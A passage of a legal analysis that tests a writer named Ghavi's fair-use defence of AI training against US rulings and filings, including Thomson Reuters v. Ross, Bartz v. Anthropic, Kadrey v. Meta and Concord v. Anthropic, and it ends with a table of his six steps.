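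The Google ruling can hurt a developer whose model has memorised books. Google won partly because a searcher could spend weeks and still get less than 16% of a book, in fragments. A company that releases a model like Llama 3.1 70B, which can reproduce a *Harry Potter* novel, can't say, as Google could, that it built its system to prevent people from extracting a book. A developer whose model has memorised very little is in a much better position, so the comparison with Google depends on the model.

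Some chatbots also look up and copy web pages while answering a question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Ghavi's argument about training doesn't cover this technique, which Charlesworth treats as further unlicensed copying of expressive content. The technique resembles a search engine if the chatbot gives a short answer and a link, but much less so if the answer saves the user from reading the article.

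### Readers, robots and competitors

Matthew Butterick, a font designer and lawyer, revived his lapsed law licence in 2022 and later sued Stability AI and Midjourney for the three artists with the lawyer Joseph Saveri, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Billion-Dollar Copyright Battle Starts With a Font Designer*. In *Will AI obliterate the rule of law*, Butterick says that artists can live with competition and that the "core objection" is to products built on "massive violations of law". He assumes that training is infringement, which the artists still have to prove, because under the Copyright Act fair use isn't infringement.

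Butterick's stronger point comes from the law professor James Grimmelmann, whom he quotes at length. Grimmelmann noticed in 2016 that fair use had begun to favour machines over people. A researcher may run software over a million books for free, while a scholar who wants to read a few of them closely has to pay. Butterick fears that companies will hand more activities to machines to escape rules that bind humans.

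Sag's theory gives a good reply when software only analyzes books. The scholar pays because she receives the author's expression, which the software's owner does not receive. Authors mostly earn their living from readers, so exempting software that only counts words costs them little. The reply is weaker when the software also generates text. Google's software indexed the lighthouse novel to help people find it, whereas a text model trained on the same novel can generate a different lighthouse story for someone who might otherwise have bought the novel.

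Defenders can answer that Accolade didn't send anyone to Sega's games either. Reinhardt held that merely enabling the copier to "enter the market for works of the same type" does not defeat fair use. He also counted the extra games as a public benefit, since copyright exists to encourage new creative work. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, also by Lee, similarly argues that a model's ability to generate serves a fair use purpose because people can use it to create new, non-infringing works.

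The Copyright Office didn't accept this reading of the software cases. It said that Accolade and Connectix had copied code to get past a technical barrier to making compatible products, while training on pictures or recordings to generate similar ones does more than remove such a barrier. The Office also thought that market dilution, from a flood of competing works, could count as harm, though it admitted that this was uncharted territory. EFF replied in an article, republished on Techdirt as *The U.S. Copyright Office’s Draft Report On AI Training*, which calls the report rushed and says it "bungles" fair use. Lee, too, rejects the dilution theory.

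The Office has the better argument about what happened in *Sega*. Accolade had written its own games and needed only to learn how to make them run on Sega's console. Reinhardt stressed that there was no evidence it had tried to avoid doing its own creative work, whereas someone who asks a model for a novel is avoiding that work. Reinhardt also observed that people who play video games usually buy several, so a new football game needn't replace an old one. The same is true of people who read novels, but probably not of a company that needs one picture for its website.

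EFF and Lee have the stronger argument on the general rule. Neither *Sega* nor *Connectix* treats lawful competition as a reason to forbid intermediate copying, and in *Connectix* the competition was direct. A court that wants to count competition from non-infringing outputs against AI developers will have to explain why those cases don't control. It could say that they concerned functional code, or that the scale is different. Thompson Coburn points out that two judges in the same California court have disagreed about how much intermediate copying matters.

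All five rulings also predate *Warhol*, which requires a further justification when a copier's purpose overlaps with the original's. The Google ruling easily meets that requirement, because Leval had already asked for a justification and found one in the information that Google provided about each book. A developer whose model writes novels can't use that justification and has to offer another, such as the value of the new technology or of the works that people make with it.

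## What have US courts decided, and which parts of the argument did they accept?

No appeals court has yet decided whether training a generative model is fair use. In June 2025, two trial judges in San Francisco each ruled for the developer on training, but their reasons partly conflict. The only appellate ruling on AI training went against the developer, and it concerned a non-generative search engine. So far, judges have accepted Ghavi's account of why developers copy more readily than his account of what they take.

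### A search engine trained on Westlaw's headnotes

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, which are short statements of the points of law in a judgment. A rival, Ross Intelligence, set out to build a search engine that would answer plain-language questions with passages from judgments. Ross asked to license Westlaw's content, but Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor.

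Ross then bought about 25,000 training memos from a company called LegalEase. Each memo posed a legal question and offered four to six passages from judgments, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The lawyers who wrote the memos used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions. For example, if a headnote stated that an original work needs some minimal creativity, the memo might ask whether an original work needs to be creative. The "great" passage was usually the one to which Westlaw had linked the headnote, so Ross's system learned partly from Westlaw's matching of legal points to judgments.

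Bibas (2025), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, held that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes and that fair use did not excuse it. This was a trial court ruling, although Bibas is an appeals judge. In 2023 he had left fair use to a jury, which he now said was a mistake. He gave Ross the second factor, because headnotes are not very creative, and the third, because Ross showed its users only judgments, not headnotes. Thomson Reuters won the first and fourth factors, which carry the most weight. Ross therefore lost even though it had kept the copied works from the public, as Ghavi's fifth step requires.

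Bibas found the first factor tricky because Ross had copied only at an intermediate stage, turning the text into numerical data about how legal words relate. Ross relied on *Sega* and *Connectix*, which Bibas had thought in 2023 might help it. He now set them aside because they concerned computer code, which is mostly functional, and because the copiers had needed to copy the code to reach the unprotected ideas in it. Ross didn't need to copy the headnotes, since anyone can read a judgment and write a question about it. Bibas then applied *Warhol* and found that Ross had used the headnotes commercially, to build a legal research tool that competed with Westlaw.

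Bibas's ruling on the fourth factor could matter more to other developers. Ross meant to replace Westlaw, which was enough to show market harm, but Bibas also counted harm to a potential market for data to train legal AI, whether or not Thomson Reuters had used its headnotes that way. Ross had to prove that its copying would not damage these markets, and it produced too little evidence.

The Third Circuit affirmed the decision on 29 September 2026. It was the first ruling by a US appeals court on fair use in AI training, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the three-judge panel in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had run advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, and some law firms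 had switched to it.

Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, sides with copyright owners, but Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the Third Circuit's ruling a disservice to fair use.

Both Bibas and the appeals court stressed that Ross's tool was not generative, but that distinction doesn't clearly favour either side. A generative model can produce new works, which gives its developer a better claim to a further purpose than Ross had. It can also produce text that readers use in place of the originals, whereas Ross never showed anyone a substitute for a headnote. Copyright lawyers expect the pending suits to test the court's reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. I think that reasoning is most dangerous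 for developers who train a specialised model on a publisher's work to take that publisher's customers, and applies less easily to a general-purpose chatbot.

### Anthropic's two libraries

The writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic over their books. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from shadow libraries, websites that distribute books without the copyright owners' permission. It later hired a former head of Google's book-scanning partnerships and bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper.

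Judge Alsup ruled on 23 June 2025. Because he examined each use separately, Anthropic won on two and lost on one:

- Training was fair use, and he called it "exceedingly transformative".
- Scanning the purchased books was also fair use. Anthropic had merely replaced each paper copy with a digital one that it didn't share.
- Building a permanent library from pirated copies was not fair use. Anthropic had kept the books for general purposes.

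On training, Alsup accepted most of Ghavi's second step. He compared the models to a reader who wants to become a writer, and thought Anthropic had trained them to create something different rather than to replace the books. He also separated input claims from output claims, as Ghavi does in his first step. The writers had not alleged that Claude gave anyone an infringing copy of their books, and Alsup said the case would have been different if it had.

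Alsup did not accept Ghavi's third step. He decided the second fair use factor against Anthropic because the books contained expression that Anthropic valued. He also assumed that the models had retained compressed copies of the books. He still found that training was fair use because Anthropic had placed filters between the models and the public. Memorisation is therefore a smaller legal risk for a company that runs its own chatbot behind filters than for one that releases its model.

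The dispute over the pirated library remained for trial. Alsup certified a class of copyright owners in July, and Anthropic agreed in September to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works. The Copyright Act allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work without proof of loss, and the top of that range requires wilful infringement. If Anthropic had lost on every work, it would have faced at least $360 million in damages, and in theory as much as $72 billion. The settlement money was for acquiring and keeping pirated books, though many reports treated it as a defeat for AI training. Because the case settled, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's ruling on training.

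### Meta's victory and market dilution

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on books from shadow libraries. Chhabria also found training highly transformative, and he granted Meta summary judgment, a ruling without trial. But he limited the decision to the thirteen plaintiffs, saying they had made the wrong arguments and had failed to gather evidence for the right one.

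The authors' first argument was that Llama could reproduce their books. Even with prompts designed to draw out the text, their own expert got no more than about 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the books. Cooper and colleagues' results for Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* are consistent with this, but their results for *Harry Potter* show that other authors could bring much better evidence against the same family of models.

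The authors also argued that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training. Chhabria rejected this as circular. Alsup had likewise held that the Copyright Act doesn't entitle authors to that market. Bibas took the opposite view in *Ross*, so trial judges are divided. The Third Circuit's affirmance makes Bibas's result more authoritative but doesn't bind judges in California.

On the second factor, Meta made an argument very close to Ghavi's third step. It said that it had used the books only to access their functional elements, such as statistical relationships between words. Chhabria replied that word order, word choice and grammar are how people express their ideas. This is the most direct judicial rejection of Ghavi's third step. Meta did not lose the case over this, because the second factor usually carries little weight and Chhabria thought that copying entire books was reasonable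 for Meta's transformative purpose.

Chhabria thought the authors could have won on market dilution, the harm from a flood of competing works. Courts usually look for a substitute that takes expression from the plaintiff's own work. Chhabria argued that the scale of generative AI justifies looking further, since one person can use a model to produce countless books with a tiny fraction of the usual time and effort. He thought established novelists might lose little, while unknown writers of romance or spy fiction might never find enough readers to keep writing. He suggested that training on protected works without permission would probably be illegal in most cases.

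These remarks are dicta, meaning the judge did not need them to decide the case, so no other court has to follow them. The authors had barely argued dilution. Meta had offered expert evidence that Llama's release had no noticeable effect on sales of their books, and the authors had no substantive rebuttal.

Proving dilution would be difficult even for well-prepared plaintiffs. Suppose a romance writer's sales fall from 3,000 copies a year to 2,400 after generated novels reach the market. The developer can answer that she would have lost 500 of those 600 sales anyway to novels from a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books. If so, the unlicensed copying accounts for 100. Estimating the losses from that hypothetical model would require an economist and probably a comparison between models, and neither side has much reason to trust the other's experiment.

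### Where the two judges disagree

Alsup rejected the idea that competition from new, non-infringing works counts against a developer. He said the authors might as well complain that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of competing books. He cited *Sega* and held that the Copyright Act exists to encourage original work, not to shield authors from competition. Chhabria thought the comparison was poor because a class of schoolchildren cannot supply a whole market.

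Alsup's reasoning follows the precedents more closely than Chhabria's, though Chhabria's fits the facts better. The statute requires courts to consider how the use affects the market for the work, and it contains no exception for effects that come through non-infringing products. But Chhabria had to rely on the new scale of the problem to depart from *Sega* and *Connectix*. The Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from both judges, would have to settle the disagreement.

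Neither judge quite endorsed Ghavi's sixth step, that the economic fear is overblown. Alsup held that this kind of loss is legally irrelevant, without finding that authors would do well. Chhabria considered it relevant but held that these authors hadn't proved it.

The judges also differ on piracy. Alsup doubted that any developer could justify downloading a book from a shadow library when it could have bought one, even if it trained on the copy and deleted it the same day. He didn't have to decide the point because Anthropic had kept its copies. Chhabria thought a court should judge the download by its ultimate purpose, which was training. The piracy could still count against Meta if it had helped the shadow libraries to operate, but the authors had no evidence of that. He let them continue with a separate claim that Meta had distributed books to others while downloading them through a file-sharing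 network.

Ghavi's essay refers to "publicly available data", a phrase that covers both a newspaper's open website and a collection of pirated novels, since anyone with an internet connection can reach either. In *Bartz*, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books. A defence of training that does not address how the developer got its copies leaves out a question that a court may treat as decisive.

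### The artists' case

The dismissals Ghavi cited in *Andersen v. Stability AI* support less of his position than he suggests. In October 2023 Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the artists' complaint but allowed them to amend it. McKernan and Ortiz had not registered their copyrights, and the complaint did not explain clearly what Midjourney and DeviantArt had done. Orrick also doubted that every picture Stable Diffusion produces is a derivative work. None of these grounds concerned fair use. He allowed Andersen to continue with her claim that Stability AI had copied her registered works for training, which is the claim Ghavi's argument is meant to defeat.

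The artists filed a more detailed complaint with additional plaintiffs. In August 2024 Orrick let their main copyright claims proceed, including the claim that Stable Diffusion itself contains copies of protected works and a claim that Stability AI induced others to infringe. He noted that Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, had boasted of compressing 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file. He permanently dismissed the claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act.

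At that stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks only whether they would amount to infringement, so the artists have not yet proved their claims. Searches found no fair use ruling in their case as of early December 2026, nearly four years after they sued.

### Briefs and hearings in 2026

The fair use dispute is furthest along in *Concord v. Anthropic*, where music publishers are suing over song lyrics. In March the publishers asked Judge Eumi Lee in California to rule that Anthropic infringed the lyrics of 499 songs both in training and in Claude's outputs (PayAuthors, *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026). Anthropic responded in April with its own motion, arguing that training on lyrics is fair use and that users, not the company, cause any lyrics to appear (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against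 the music publishers*, 2026). Much like Ghavi, Anthropic both defends training and answers claims about outputs.

Lee's remarks at hearings, which are not rulings, have given each side some reason for hope. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that on 21 October she appeared open to the view that training on lyrics is fair use, and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be too. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer': Fair Use Fight Irks Anthropic Judge* reports that nine days later she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output at issue. Her remarks show that separating training from outputs, as Ghavi recommends, is harder when the plaintiffs have evidence about both.

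On 4 November a federal judge in California dismissed publishers' claims against Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, over more than 20,000 songs. The publishers may amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. The dismissal does not show that a court has accepted Anthropic's fair use defence.

The federal government has sided with OpenAI in New York, where the *New York Times* is suing the company over the use of millions of news articles (Associated Press, *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*, 2026). The Justice Department, which isn't a party to the case, gave the government's view in a 20-page statement of interest. It argued that compulsory "paid licensing" would put American AI companies at a competitive disadvantage (Albanese, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*, 2026).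 The department also called the use of works for training new and transformative, according to Fischer and Flynn's *Scoop* (2026), which reported that the filing had surprised key agencies.

The brief repeats two of Ghavi's main themes, transformation and competition with rivals abroad. The judge may consider it but doesn't have to follow it. Its competitiveness argument could matter under the fourth factor, since Bibas, following the Supreme Court, also considered any public benefit from the copying. Chhabria rejected a stronger version of the argument, that rulings against developers would stop the technology. He called this ridiculous because companies that expect to earn so much from the technology can find a way to pay authors.

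Ross pointed the Third Circuit to the Justice Department's statement, and Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support Ross's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. Ross lost before the end of that month.

Searches found no fair use ruling in the OpenAI litigation, in *In re Mosaic* (a suit by authors against the software company Databricks and its subsidiary MosaicML), or in Getty's American suit against Stability AI. Getty moved that suit from Delaware to California in August 2025, and lost its main copyright claim in England that November. The Third Circuit's ruling in *Ross* would have bound a trial judge in Delaware but does not bind one in California.

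### Ghavi's steps and the rulings

*Ross* is the only case in this table that has reached an appeals court. Trial courts have ruled on fair use in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, but not in *Andersen* or *Concord*.

| Ghavi's step | Result so far | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Input and output claims raise separate questions | Accepted | *Bartz* treated them separately. |
| 2. Developers train models to build something new, not to replace the originals | Accepted for generative models; rejected for a competing search tool | *Bartz* and *Kadrey* accepted it. *Ross* rejected it. |
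| 3. Training focuses on facts and functional elements | Rejected | *Kadrey* rejected it directly, and *Bartz* counted the books' expression against Anthropic. |
| 4. Older cases allow developers to copy whole works | Partly accepted | *Bartz* and *Kadrey* allowed the copying of whole books for training. In *Ross*, Bibas set aside the software cases. |
| 5. A model that operates correctly does not reproduce the originals | Undecided in general | The authors in *Kadrey* could extract very little, and those in *Bartz* alleged no infringing outputs. The question is open for lyrics in *Concord* and for images in *Andersen*. |
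| 6. The fear of economic harm is overblown | Undecided | *Bartz* treated competition from new works as legally irrelevant. *Kadrey* treated it as relevant but unproved. Bibas found harm to actual and potential markets in *Ross*. |
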